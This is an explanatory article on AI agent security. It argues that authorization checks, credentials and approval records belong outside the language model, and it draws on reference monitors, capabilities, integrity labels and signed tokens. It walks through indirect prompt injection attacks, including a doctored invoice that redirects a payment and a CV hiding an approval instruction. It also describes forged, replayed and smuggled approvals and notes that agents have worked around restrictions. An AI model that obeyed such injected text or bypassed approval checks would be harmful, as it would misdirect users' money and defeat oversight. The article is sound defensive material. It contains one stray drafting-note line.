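# Keeping Authorization Outside the Language Model in AI Agents

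## Agents, tool calls and authorization state

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending email, editing files, querying a database or moving money. Before the agent takes an action, something has to determine whether that action is allowed. In ordinary software, a programmer decides most of this in advance by writing code that fixes what the program can do and when. An agent chooses its actions while it runs, based on text, some of which comes from strangers.

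Many recent designs do not let the model decide which actions are authorized. They keep the rules, the credentials and the record of who approved what where the model cannot read or write them, and ordinary code checks each requested action against them before it runs. This has become urgent because agents now have many tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. A growing share of these tools make changes rather than only look up information.

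### The agent loop

A language model produces output, and other software acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The program around the model, called the runtime, runs the tool calls. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes nearly the same cycle. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a $120 invoice to a supplier at account S.

1. The runtime sends the model the user's request, along with a definition of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. Here one tool reads files and another makes payments.
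2. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. The first call is to open the invoice.
3. The runtime extracts the arguments and runs the tool.
4. The runtime sends the whole conversation back to the model, now with the text of the invoice at the end.
5. The model returns another tool call, this time for a payment of $120, and the runtime runs that too. The cycle goes on until the model returns an ordinary answer instead of a tool call.

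If the invoice text names account X instead of S, nothing in those five steps prevents the money from going to X. The payment tool needs an account number, and the model can supply X, which is well-formed.

The model's context, meaning all the text it has to work from, combines text from very different sources, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the invoice. It also includes the tool definitions, which OpenAI inserts into the system message, the block of developer instructions that governs the conversation. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already has. A refund tool, for instance, can take the order number from the application's own code. This advice is meant to make tool calls more reliable, but it also improves security, because text in an invoice cannot change an argument that the model never supplies.

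Some tools don't run on the developer's side. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, for example. Those calls usually become visible to the application only after they have finished, so a check inside the application comes too late to stop them.

### Prompt injection

The wrong account number could be a clerical error or the result of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in the user's own message, from indirect injection, which arrives in material the agent reads while working. A doctored invoice is indirect injection, and the user who forwards it has done nothing wrong. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it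 may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does.

SQL injection is a similar problem in web development. A website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command. Parameterized queries prevent this. The developer writes the command with a placeholder, which fixes its structure before the visitor's input is added. The database then treats the input only as a value, so nothing the visitor types can change the command.

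A database can separate commands from values because SQL has a grammar and a parser that applies it. As Narisetty and colleagues point out, natural language has no grammar that marks some sentences as orders and others as content, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C makes the same point at a lower level, noting that the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can put delimiters around the invoice or label it as untrusted, which helps, but such markings "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

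*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that the gap is permanent. A model turns each token into a vector, and "pay" becomes the same vector whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. If a detector must guess from a vector whether its source is trusted, and trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the two sources' distributions of vectors, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Any overlap means some error, so no defense entirely inside the model can guarantee perfect separation.

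I would not lean on this too heavily → 

[drafting slip: please delete this line]

The overlap is obvious for the raw vectors. Deeper in the network, where the model has already mixed each token with the tokens around it, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it, which weakens their argument. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a nonzero error can still be very small. The theorem also does not apply to systems in which an external policy engine authorizes the tool calls.

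Measured success rates for prompt injection have become small. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026) gave OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, with about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeding. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successes in 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a more general test. Such rates may be good enough for an agent that summarizes news, but for one that pays invoices, 3.77% is about one success in 27 attempts, and an attacker can send many invoices with little effort.

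Input filtering does not reliably stop prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes effective attacks as increasingly similar to social engineering, using a plausible business story instead of a crude command. Classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks because detecting them is like detecting a lie without the context needed to recognize it. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so a separate system caps the refunds.

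### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), the attacker "controls content, not code". The attacker can write the invoice, an email, a web page or a support ticket, but cannot alter the runtime, the tools or the policy. Narisetty and colleagues add that the attacker knows how the defense works and can keep refining the attack. They trust the developer's instructions and the user's own message, and distrust everything else, including the agent's saved memory and the output of other agents. They concede that this is a weakness when a user pastes in a stranger's text, because that text then gets the same trust as the user's own words.

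If hostile content can steer the model, the runtime has to treat the model's output as an untrusted request. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) build a runtime that treats every tool call as untrusted data until it passes a policy check. One advantage is that the runtime doesn't need to know what caused a bad call. Mellafe Zuvic notes that a hidden trigger planted in the model's weights and an instruction planted in an invoice lead to the same proposed payment, and the same check stops both. The check covers only actions, so it doesn't stop a misleading answer to the user.

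The agent can still use what it reads, as it must to pay an invoice. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) separates influence over a proposed tool call from authority to execute it, and *AIRGuard* (2026) states the principle as "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." When this separation fails, the agent becomes a confused deputy, an older security term for a program that someone with less authority induces to misuse its own authority.

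### What authorization state contains and where it sits

Authorization state is everything that determines whether an action is allowed. For the invoice, it includes a policy (which accounts belong to suppliers), a credential (the key the bank accepts), an approval record (the user's confirmation of $120 to S) and a budget (a daily limit and a running total of what the agent has spent). A valid bank key does not by itself authorize the agent to pay X. Surapani and colleagues stress that authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether that party may take a particular action.

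Developers also need to separate tool exposure from per-call authorization. Tool exposure determines which tools an agent can call at all, while per-call authorization checks one concrete call and its arguments. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for the agent's own host, has separate mechanisms for each. Exposing the payment tool lets the agent make payments, but it does not determine whether the agent may pay X. A format check cannot determine that either, because X has the right format.

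Each part of the state can sit in several places, and the place determines what a manipulated agent can do to it.

| Location | Example | Exposure to a manipulated agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | An instruction to pay only known suppliers; a "yes" in the chat | The model reads it next to the attacker's text, which can contradict or imitate it |
| A file the agent can write | A permissions file or approval log in the working folder | The agent can edit the file and then act under the new rules |
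| The agent's host | A check inside the application; a bank key on the same machine | Safe only while no tool reaches it; a tool that runs shell commands might |
| A separate service | A gateway with its own policy and bank key | The agent can only submit requests, unless another route to the bank exists |

Designs differ in how far they trust the host. Mellafe Zuvic argues that the check can run inside the application, in a neighboring process or in a central gateway with equal security, provided that every consequential call passes through it and the model cannot influence the policy. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, assume that the agent is fully hostile and can reach everything on its host, including any stored credentials. The two designs assume different attackers. A coding agent with a shell may be able to rewrite the application around it, while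 an agent that can only read invoices and request payments cannot.

Moving the policy outside the model is not enough if the model still supplies its contents. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may derive from model output at any stage, even indirectly. Suppose the agent read a fraudulent email last week and added X to the supplier list. This week's check would find X on the list and allow the payment. The interface in *Agenra* (2026) lets the agent request calls but not change policy, register values or issue approvals.

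### Forged, replayed and smuggled approvals

Many agents ask a person for approval before taking a risky step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems with some form of runtime approval. An approval is authorization state, and Kodathala and colleagues define several ways an agent can abuse one.

A forged approval is one that nobody gave but the system accepts. For example, an invoice might include a note that the finance department has cleared payment to X, and the system might treat that note as confirmation. Sankar and colleagues prevent this by not counting text in tool outputs as evidence and accepting only confirmations that reach the runtime through a trusted channel.

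A replayed approval is a real approval used again. For example, the user confirms a $120 payment to S once, but S receives $240. This can happen without an attacker. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) describes a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds but the acknowledgement is lost, so the agent submits the request again and the issuer creates a new single-use token for it. The system uses each token only once, but $1,000 leaves the account. To prevent this, the system needs a record of the confirmation and how many executions it permits, and that record must survive retries and crashes.

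A smuggled approval is a real approval used for a different action. For example, the user approves a $120 payment to S, and the agent uses that approval to pay X. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, LangChain's interrupt function and ChatGPT Actions tie approval to the abstract tool rather than the literal command, so permission to "make a payment" covers a payment to X as well as one to S.

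Approval binding counters smuggling by making an approval valid only for the exact action the user saw and approved. (*I-HITL* (2026) uses the term more broadly to mean that no adversary can make a service accept an approval the human did not grant.) Kodathala and colleagues point to a similar requirement in European payment rules, under which the payer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be tied to both, and changing either must void the code. Binding does not help a user who sees an action they should reject and approves it anyway.

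### Who decides whether X may be paid

If the runtime executes any well-formed call the model produces, then in practice the author of the invoice can decide which account the call uses. Code outside the model can prevent this only if it has its own source for the right account. Here it does, because the user named S, so a simple comparison would catch the substitution.

Users often give less specific instructions. Someone who writes "pay this invoice" has authorized a payment without saying where it should go, and the only account number available is in the untrusted document. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* frames the problem as letting such information fill in the details of authority the user has already granted without creating new authority. The company's own supplier list can make that distinction for suppliers already on it. But if a supplier has changed banks and X is its real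 new account, the list will block a legitimate payment until somebody confirms X without relying on the invoice or the agent, for example by calling a phone number the company already had.

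## Theory of reference monitors, capabilities and data labels

Designers of operating systems faced a version of the invoice problem in the 1960s and 1970s. Several people shared one computer, and many ran programs written by others, so the system had to keep those programs away from the wrong files. The designers tried checking every access in one small component, replacing general permissions with references to specific objects, and labeling data by how trustworthy it was. Developers of agent defenses now reuse all three ideas, but the ideas depend on conditions, and a language model can break some that an ordinary program would meet.

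### Reference monitors

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported on the US Air Force's problem of letting people with different security clearances share the same computers. Most existing defenses kept outsiders away from the computer, but Anderson's panel assumed that the attacker was a legitimate user who could write and run programs.

The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list amounts to a table, the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or program that acts), a column for each object (a file, device or program that a subject acts on) and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the component that does the checking:

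- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

GCOS III, a mainframe operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitoring. To read or write anything outside that area, the program called the operating system's supervisor, which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not cover every access. Even if the supervisor is counted as the checking component, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to verify. On tampering, Anderson noted that several test teams had already broken into the system.

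A reference monitor has to be small because only a complete analysis can show that it is secure, and only a small component can be analyzed completely. Testing can find flaws, but a team that fails to break into a system may have missed one.

An invoice agent can fail each requirement too. If the agent can write to the supplier list, an injected instruction can make it add account X. If the check covers the payment tool but the agent can also reach the bank through a browser, a payment can bypass the check. And if a second language model judges whether each payment looks legitimate, nobody can fully analyze that model. Narisetty and colleagues see a milder form of this last problem in defenses such as Progent, where ordinary code applies the rules but a language model writes them.

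*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, three of which matter most here. One of these, complete mediation, is a stricter form of Anderson's second requirement. It covers startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and it calls for skepticism about reusing the results of earlier checks. If the runtime confirms in the morning that S is an approved supplier and reuses that result in the afternoon, a payment to S will still go through even if the company removed S at noon.

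Fail-safe defaults means refusing everything that no rule permits. For example, a company could list the accounts its agent may pay. If it leaves out a real supplier, the agent can't pay that supplier, who will soon complain. If the company instead lists accounts known to be fraudulent and misses one, the agent could send money to it, possibly without anyone noticing.

Least privilege means giving each program only the authority its job requires. This limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs to investigate afterwards. It is harder to apply to agents, as Bucci, Caballero and colleagues point out in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards. Conventional software specifies in advance how it will do a task, but an agent works that out as it goes, so the least authority it needs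 keeps changing.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security work, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A developer who adds an agent to existing systems therefore can't assume that those systems check every access.

A reference monitor that meets Anderson's requirements guarantees that no access breaks the policy. This guarantee depends on correct user identification, working hardware, and secure communications and premises. The monitor enforces whatever policy it is given. Suppose the policy's only entry for payments lets this agent use the payment tool on behalf of this user. A perfect monitor would let the agent pay X because that entry permits it.

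### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure of this kind that happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The failure involved a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run.

The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare wanted to know which language features people used, so its staff had the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a license to write files in SYSX, which also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

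A user who had learned the name of the billing file, BILL, ran the compiler and gave that name as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked that the compiler had the license and opened the file, and the compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

The operating system checked the caller's identity and correctly found that the caller, the compiler, was allowed to write in SYSX. Checking the user's identity instead would have protected BILL, but it would have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics whenever the user had no rights in SYSX. Giving every user the right to write STAT would have fixed that, but it would also have let any user tamper with the statistics.

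Hardy found that checking the file name was no better. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to it, and the directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the output code. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

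The output code was correct until the staff added the license, which gave the compiler authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, but no way to specify which to use. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose between the two. The compiler could now open the debugging file with only the user's authority, so a request for BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and other things besides files needed protecting. The rules for opening a file grew to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

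In the invoice example, the agent is in the compiler's position. It acts with the company's bank key, and the invoice supplies the payee much as the Tymshare user supplied the file name. The bank checks the key and correctly concludes that the request comes from its customer. Tymshare could rewrite its compiler to switch to the right authority at the right line of code, but that fix helps less here because a developer cannot rely on a model to keep the company's wishes separate from the invoice's text.

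### Capabilities and access lists

The loss of the billing file convinced Hardy that systems needed capabilities, an idea then about twelve years old. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965; journal article 1966) defined basic operations for running several people's computations on one machine, protecting them from each other and letting them share memory and other objects. In this design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability names one object and carries the right to use it in certain ways. A program can select an entry from its list, but it can't make up a new one. A subordinate process starts with an empty list, and its parent decides which capabilities to put there and can later remove them. This lets a programmer test an unfinished procedure without exposing anything else to its mistakes.

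In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it only for statistics. The user would supply the debugging file as a capability instead of a name. A user without a capability for BILL could not supply it as the debugging file, so the compiler would need no rule about BILL.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) identifies two properties behind this. One is that a program cannot designate an object without also presenting authority over it. The other is the absence of ambient authority, meaning authority that applies to whatever a program does without the program selecting it. Opening a file in Unix uses ambient authority because the program presents only a file name, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under. Removing ambient authority is not enough by itself, because a program that tries each credential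 it holds until one works is about as easy to confuse as the compiler was.

The usual alternative to capabilities is the access control list, which is attached to an object and records who may use it. The standard Unix and Windows NT file systems work this way. In the access matrix, an access control list is a column and a capability list is a row, so many people have treated the two as different ways of storing the same table. Miller and colleagues reply that the table shows permissions only at one moment, and that the two designs differ in who can change it and how.

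| Task | With an access list | With capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation: Bob wants Carol to use Alice's file | Alice edits the list, or Bob lends Carol his password | Bob passes Carol a capability |
| Attenuation: Bob wants a program to read just one file | The program normally runs with all of Bob's rights | Bob gives the program a read capability for that file |
| Revocation: Alice wants to end Bob's access | Alice deletes Bob's entry | Alice switches off an intermediary that she set up beforehand |

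Access lists make revocation simpler and let an owner see at a glance who has access, but they are worse at recording how people got it. If Alice adds Carol because Bob asked, the log shows Alice's change but not Bob's request. Bucci and colleagues observe that if Carol later misuses the file, Alice may not know who Carol is or whom to hold responsible.

### Objections to capabilities

Alice can't take back a capability she has given Bob, as critics have long argued, but she can arrange to cut off the access it provides. She creates an intermediary that forwards Bob's requests to the file, gives Bob a capability for the intermediary and keeps control of its off switch. When she switches it off, Bob still has his capability, but neither he nor anyone he shared it with can use it to reach the file. David Redell described this method in 1974, and Miller and colleagues list a system that implemented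 it.

A second objection is that a system can't control how capabilities spread. W. E. Boebert argued this in 1984 using military secrecy rules, under which nobody may read information above their clearance or write to a place below it. Suppose a program with low clearance holds a capability to write to a low-level file, and stores that capability in the file. A program with high clearance may read the file, so it gets the capability and can use it to copy secrets into the file, where the first program can read them.

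Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning but reject its premise that programs can put capabilities anywhere they can put data. KeyKOS, the operating system Hardy worked on, and its successor EROS treat the two separately. In such systems a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach, so removing that connection stops the capability from spreading. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal verification that systems with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce the secrecy rules.

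In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace the supposed impossibility proofs to a shared assumption that a system controls access only by changing who holds which capabilities. But in the revocation example, the intermediary is a program that can change what access it allows while everyone's capabilities stay the same.

Gutmann (2015), a security researcher, argued on a cryptography mailing list that anyone can demolish "myths" by choosing examples carefully and proposing theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. His criticism goes too far on revocation and confinement, because people built systems that did both. It is more convincing as a doubt about how well the approach would carry over to ordinary computing, where access lists remained the norm.

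For agents, the confinement objection deserves more weight than Miller and colleagues give it. They concede that it holds for systems in which a capability is just a string of bits, and many credentials, including signed tokens, are strings of bits. Everything in a model's context is text, which the model can copy into an email or a web form. Their reply therefore works for an agent only if the runtime keeps the real capabilities and shows the model only placeholders, such as "supplier account 1". The model can then select the account for a payment, but the placeholder is useless to anyone else if it leaks.

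### Delegating authority to an agent

Bucci and colleagues apply the case for capabilities to agents. They would replace the question "Who are you?" with a demand for proof that the request is authorized. They start from Marc Stiegler's list of what people expect to be able to do when they share things in the physical world. People expect to delegate without delay, delegate only part of a permission, pass on a permission they received from someone else, and combine permissions from different sources. They also expect to revoke a permission, know who is responsible for its use, and do all this across organizations that don't trust each other.

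A nightclub that admits anyone who knows a member's personal code allows impersonation but not true delegation. If a member tells a friend the code, the club can't tell which of them came in, and the member can't shut the friend out without changing the code for both. With true delegation, the member could revoke the friend's access separately, and the record would show who used it. By this standard, a user who gives an agent their own bank login is letting it impersonate them.

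Banning further delegation tends to make a system less secure. If Bob may query a database but may not pass that right to a program he runs, he will probably give the program his password, which also gives it access to everything else the password opens. The log will then list the program's requests under Bob's name. Bucci and colleagues expect agents to be worse than people about this, since agents have often worked around restrictions to finish a task and the threat of punishment does little to deter them.

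Their draft describes a problem but does not test a solution. They doubt that agents can keep the secrets that capabilities depend on. They also admit that tracing responsibility loses much of its value when the agent existed for a few seconds and the person who started it wrote a harmless prompt. Alan Karp, the draft's editor, proposes that ordinary software hold every secret. The agent would have to ask this enforcer to use a secret on its behalf, and the enforcer could refuse.

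None of this helps if the capability is too broad. Suppose the runtime gives the agent a capability to make payments from the company's bank account. The agent cannot forge it, and the company can revoke it. But the capability only specifies the account the money leaves, and the receiving account is still a plain number in the tool call. An invoice can supply that number while the payment uses the company's authority, so the agent is as easy to confuse as it was with a bank key.

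Bucci and colleagues describe the general form of the confused deputy problem, which can arise when one permission covers many resources and its holder has to specify separately which resource each request is for. They recommend that the holder first derive a narrower permission for the single resource and then use only that permission.

With an agent, it matters who narrows the capability. If the model reads the invoice, requests a capability to pay X and gets one, the capability adds no protection. If the user asks the agent to pay S $120, ordinary code can create a capability to pay only S, up to $120, before the agent opens the invoice. The agent then cannot pay X, whatever the invoice contains.

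So capabilities guarantee that an agent can affect only the things it holds capabilities for. This assumes that whoever issued them chose the right payee and that nobody can forge or steal them. An agent with more than one capability also has to use each for its proper purpose. Miller and colleagues require this of any deputy, but a model may fail to do it. For example, an agent that holds capabilities for fifty suppliers could pay the wrong one because of a sentence in an invoice. The money would at least go to a company the business deals with, so the business would be more likely to recover it than if it had gone to X.

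### Integrity labels

If the user says only "pay this invoice", the runtime can't create a narrow capability in advance, but it can still track where the account number came from.

Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model stops unreliable information from flowing up into things that people rely on, whereas the military secrecy rules stop secret information from flowing down to people without clearance. As Narisetty and colleagues state Biba's rules, a subject that reads data below its own integrity level drops to the level of that data, and a subject may not write to anything above its current level. Lowering the subject's level records the contamination, so the write rule can stop it from spreading to anything at a higher level.

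The agent begins at a high level because it has read only the developer's instructions and the user's request. When it opens the invoice, which came from outside, it drops to a low level. It then requests a payment to X, and the runtime refuses because payments require a high level. The refusal doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the invoice as fraudulent or on how cleverly the attacker worded it.

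The runtime would block a payment to S for the same reason. If Biba's rules apply to the whole agent, it is useless for any task that involves reading outside data and then acting. The rules need an exception, which Narisetty and colleagues describe as endorsement through a trusted channel. The request can return to the level that a payment requires if the user confirms the payment or code finds the account number on the supplier list.

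A finer method attaches a provenance label to each value instead of to the whole agent. FIDES, for example, marks values as trusted or untrusted and checks the marks when the agent calls a tool. If the user typed account S, that number is trusted and can be used as a payee even after the agent has opened the invoice, while a number copied from the invoice is untrusted and can't be used that way. The agent can keep working because the runtime only has to stop calls that use an untrusted value for a sensitive argument.

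Labels guarantee that untrusted data does not determine a protected action without an endorsement, but only if the labels are correct from the start and follow the data everywhere it goes.

Assigning the first labels correctly is hard. Text that a user pastes in from a stranger gets the wrong label, and Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. This goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, because the developer's oversight permits actions instead of blocking them. Narisetty and colleagues also found that every system they surveyed under-specifies how labels are assigned, and they expect deployments to fail at this step.

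### Implicit flows

Labels also have to follow influence, which can pass from one value to another without any copying. Dorothy and Peter Denning worked on this problem in 1977. Consider a two-line program in which *a* is an untrusted value, either 0 or 1:

```
b := 0
if a = 1 then b := 1
```

At the end, *b* always equals *a*, although neither line copies *a* into *b*. The program sets *b* to 0 or 1, constants the programmer wrote, so a system that tracks only copying would label *b* as trusted. This is an implicit flow, in which data affects the outcome by determining what the program does.

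One remedy is to give every variable assigned inside the "if" the label of the condition. That works when *a* is 1. When *a* is 0, the assignment never runs, so a system that tracks only executed lines leaves *b* marked as trusted, even though *b* still reveals the value of *a*. Catching this case requires analyzing the program's text, including the branches it does not take.

The invoice agent has the same weakness. Suppose the supplier list contains S and another supplier, T, and something in the invoice leads the agent to pay T. The payment passes the check because the account number came from the company's own list and is correctly labeled, even though the invoice affected which number the agent chose.

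An analyst can read the branches in ordinary code, but a model makes its choice inside a neural network, where no line of code shows which input mattered. Narisetty and colleagues note that a monitor limited to tool inputs and outputs cannot observe how the model turned untrusted text into a trusted-looking argument. It is therefore safest to assume that everything a model writes depends on everything it has read. Under that assumption, the whole-agent version of Biba's rules applies again, and the agent can do nothing important after opening the invoice.

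Some designs avoid this by settling the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. CaMeL runs the plan in an interpreter, a program that executes it step by step, and tracks the source and permitted readers of each value. Its developers still demonstrated two leaks, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error that an attacker can trigger. An error can leak information because a private value may determine whether the program stops. Closing such gaps takes more analysis and code, which makes it harder to keep the checking component as small as Anderson required.

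A fixed plan also does not suit every task. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The user's request itself makes the agent's action depend on untrusted text. A system can endorse an invoice payment by checking it against a supplier list, but no comparable list exists of the meetings people might reasonably propose. In current designs the user has to endorse the action, but attackers can deceive the user, and repeated requests for approval wear the user down. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area, and know of no principled account of which such tasks can be secured.

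## What a signed token proves

On a single machine, the operating system can keep a capability, such as permission to pay supplier S up to $120, in a table that programs cannot edit. But the code that grants a permission often runs on a different machine from the service that moves the money, sometimes at a different company, so the two share no table. They can instead use a signed token, a record of permissions with a signature that shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since.

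A signature can't show what happened after the issuer signed, such as whether the company cancelled the payment or already made it. It also doesn't show that the issuer had a good reason to sign.

### Signatures and message authentication codes

A cryptographic hash function turns a record of any length into a short value of fixed length. Even a small change to the record produces a very different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same value. But a hash alone cannot protect a token, because an attacker who changes the payee can also compute the new hash. The issuer must also use a secret key that the attacker doesn't have.

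A message authentication code is a short value computed from the record and a secret key. *HMAC* (Krawczyk, 1997) describes the typical arrangement, in which two parties share the key. The issuer computes the code and attaches it to the record, and the recipient recomputes it and compares the two. HMAC builds such a code from an ordinary hash function.

The issuer signs a token with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

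Developers often call both HMACs and public-key signatures "signatures", but they differ in who can forge them. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also create one, because both operations use the same key. If the program that checks payments runs on the agent's own host, an agent that gets hold of the HMAC key can issue itself permission to pay account X. If the program uses a public key instead, the agent can't forge permission with that key, because a public key only checks signatures.

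The main advantage of HMAC is speed. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) reports about 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC, compared with 458 to create an RSA signature (a common kind of digital signature) and 27 to check one. This difference matters much less for an agent that has to wait for a language model before every payment than for a storage service that answers thousands of requests a second.

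### A token for one invoice

Suppose the company's approval service issues this token at 10:00:00 and attaches an HMAC computed with a secret key. The payment gateway, the only program with access to the bank, has the same key.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 4821 |
| Audience | Payment gateway |
| Payee | Account S |
| Amount | At most $120 |
| Expiry | 10:00:30 |
| Uses | 1 |

The audience is the service that should accept the token. If the company's payroll system trusts the same approval service, the audience field keeps the payroll system from accepting a token meant for the gateway. The last two limits, one use and a 30-second lifetime, match a sample payment policy in *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026).

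A valid HMAC shows that someone with the key issued exactly these terms. The gateway needs a clock to check whether the token has expired. It also needs current records to check whether the company has cancelled the token or someone has already used it, since either can happen after the token is issued. The table shows how the gateway checks three requests: one with an altered token, one that reuses a token, and one that presents a valid token with a call to pay X.

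| Check | What the gateway needs | Altered token | Second use | Call to pay X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication code | The shared key | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Audience | Its own name | – | Passes | Passes |
| Expiry | A clock | – | Passes | Passes |
| Payee and amount | The tool call | – | Passes | Fails |
| Cancellation | A current list of cancelled tokens | – | Passes | – |
| Uses | A current record of spent tokens | – | Fails | – |

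In the first case, the agent follows an instruction in the invoice and replaces S with X inside the token. The gateway computes the HMAC of the altered record, finds that it doesn't match the attached one, and rejects the token.

In the second case, the agent pays S at 10:00:05 and presents the same token again at 10:00:15. The token is unaltered and has 15 seconds left before it expires, so only the record of spent tokens shows that it has already been used.

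In the third case, the token is genuine and unspent, but the tool call contains account X. The gateway catches this by comparing the call with the token, which works only because the token specifies a payee.

### Why single use is hard

The gateway has to look up a token and mark it as spent in one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies can arrive together, the gateway can find both unspent, and S can receive $240. Making the step indivisible is fairly easy within a single process. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a test in which used tokens were presented again immediately and the system rejected all 452, but everything ran in a single process.

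*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), the internet standard for key-bound tokens, warns that a strict single-use check may not be feasible when a service runs on several servers behind one address that share no state. Even shared records can be briefly out of date on some servers. For payments, it is worth accepting some delay so that every server checks the same record.

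Expiry keeps that record small. The gateway can delete its entry for token 4821 after 10:00:30, because from then on it will reject the token as expired. Bucci and colleagues recommend expiry times for cancelled permissions for the same reason, but note that a permission has to last long enough to be useful.

If the gateway marks the token as spent but crashes before paying, S gets nothing. If it pays first and crashes before marking the token, S may be paid twice. Marking first is safer because an unpaid supplier will complain. But single use limits only what one token can do, so it would not have stopped the double payment that Xu and colleagues describe, in which the agent obtained a fresh token.

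### Macaroons

The holder of a token sometimes needs to pass on a version with narrower permissions. With OAuth, the most widely deployed authorization framework and the one MCP adopted, only the authorization server can narrow a token's permissions, according to *AIP* (2026). Macaroons are tokens that the holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Birgisson and colleagues designed them for cloud services as an improved form of the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

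A macaroon starts with an identifier, which the issuing service can match to a secret root key. Each restriction (the designers call them caveats) then adds a link to a chain of HMACs:

```
sig0 = HMAC(root key, identifier)
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, restriction 1)
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, restriction 2)
...
sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), restriction_i)
```

Each result becomes the key for the next step. The macaroon contains the identifier, the restrictions in order, and only the last result.

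Suppose the payment gateway gives the company's runtime a macaroon that ends in sig1 and has one restriction, "amount at most $5,000". For the invoice, the runtime adds "payee is S", "amount at most $120" and "time before 10:00:30", and gives the agent the resulting macaroon, which ends in sig4. When the agent presents it, the gateway finds the root key, recomputes the chain and compares the result with sig4. It then tests all four restrictions against the requested payment, and every one must hold.

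Anyone holding the macaroon can add a restriction because they already have the last value, which is the key for the next link. The agent can't remove the time limit, though, because the macaroon would then have to end in sig3, and the agent has only sig4. It can't compute sig3 from sig4, and it can't recompute the chain from the start without the root key. Changing "payee is S" to "payee is X" fails for the same reason. The agent could add "amount at most $1,000", but the $120 limit would still apply.

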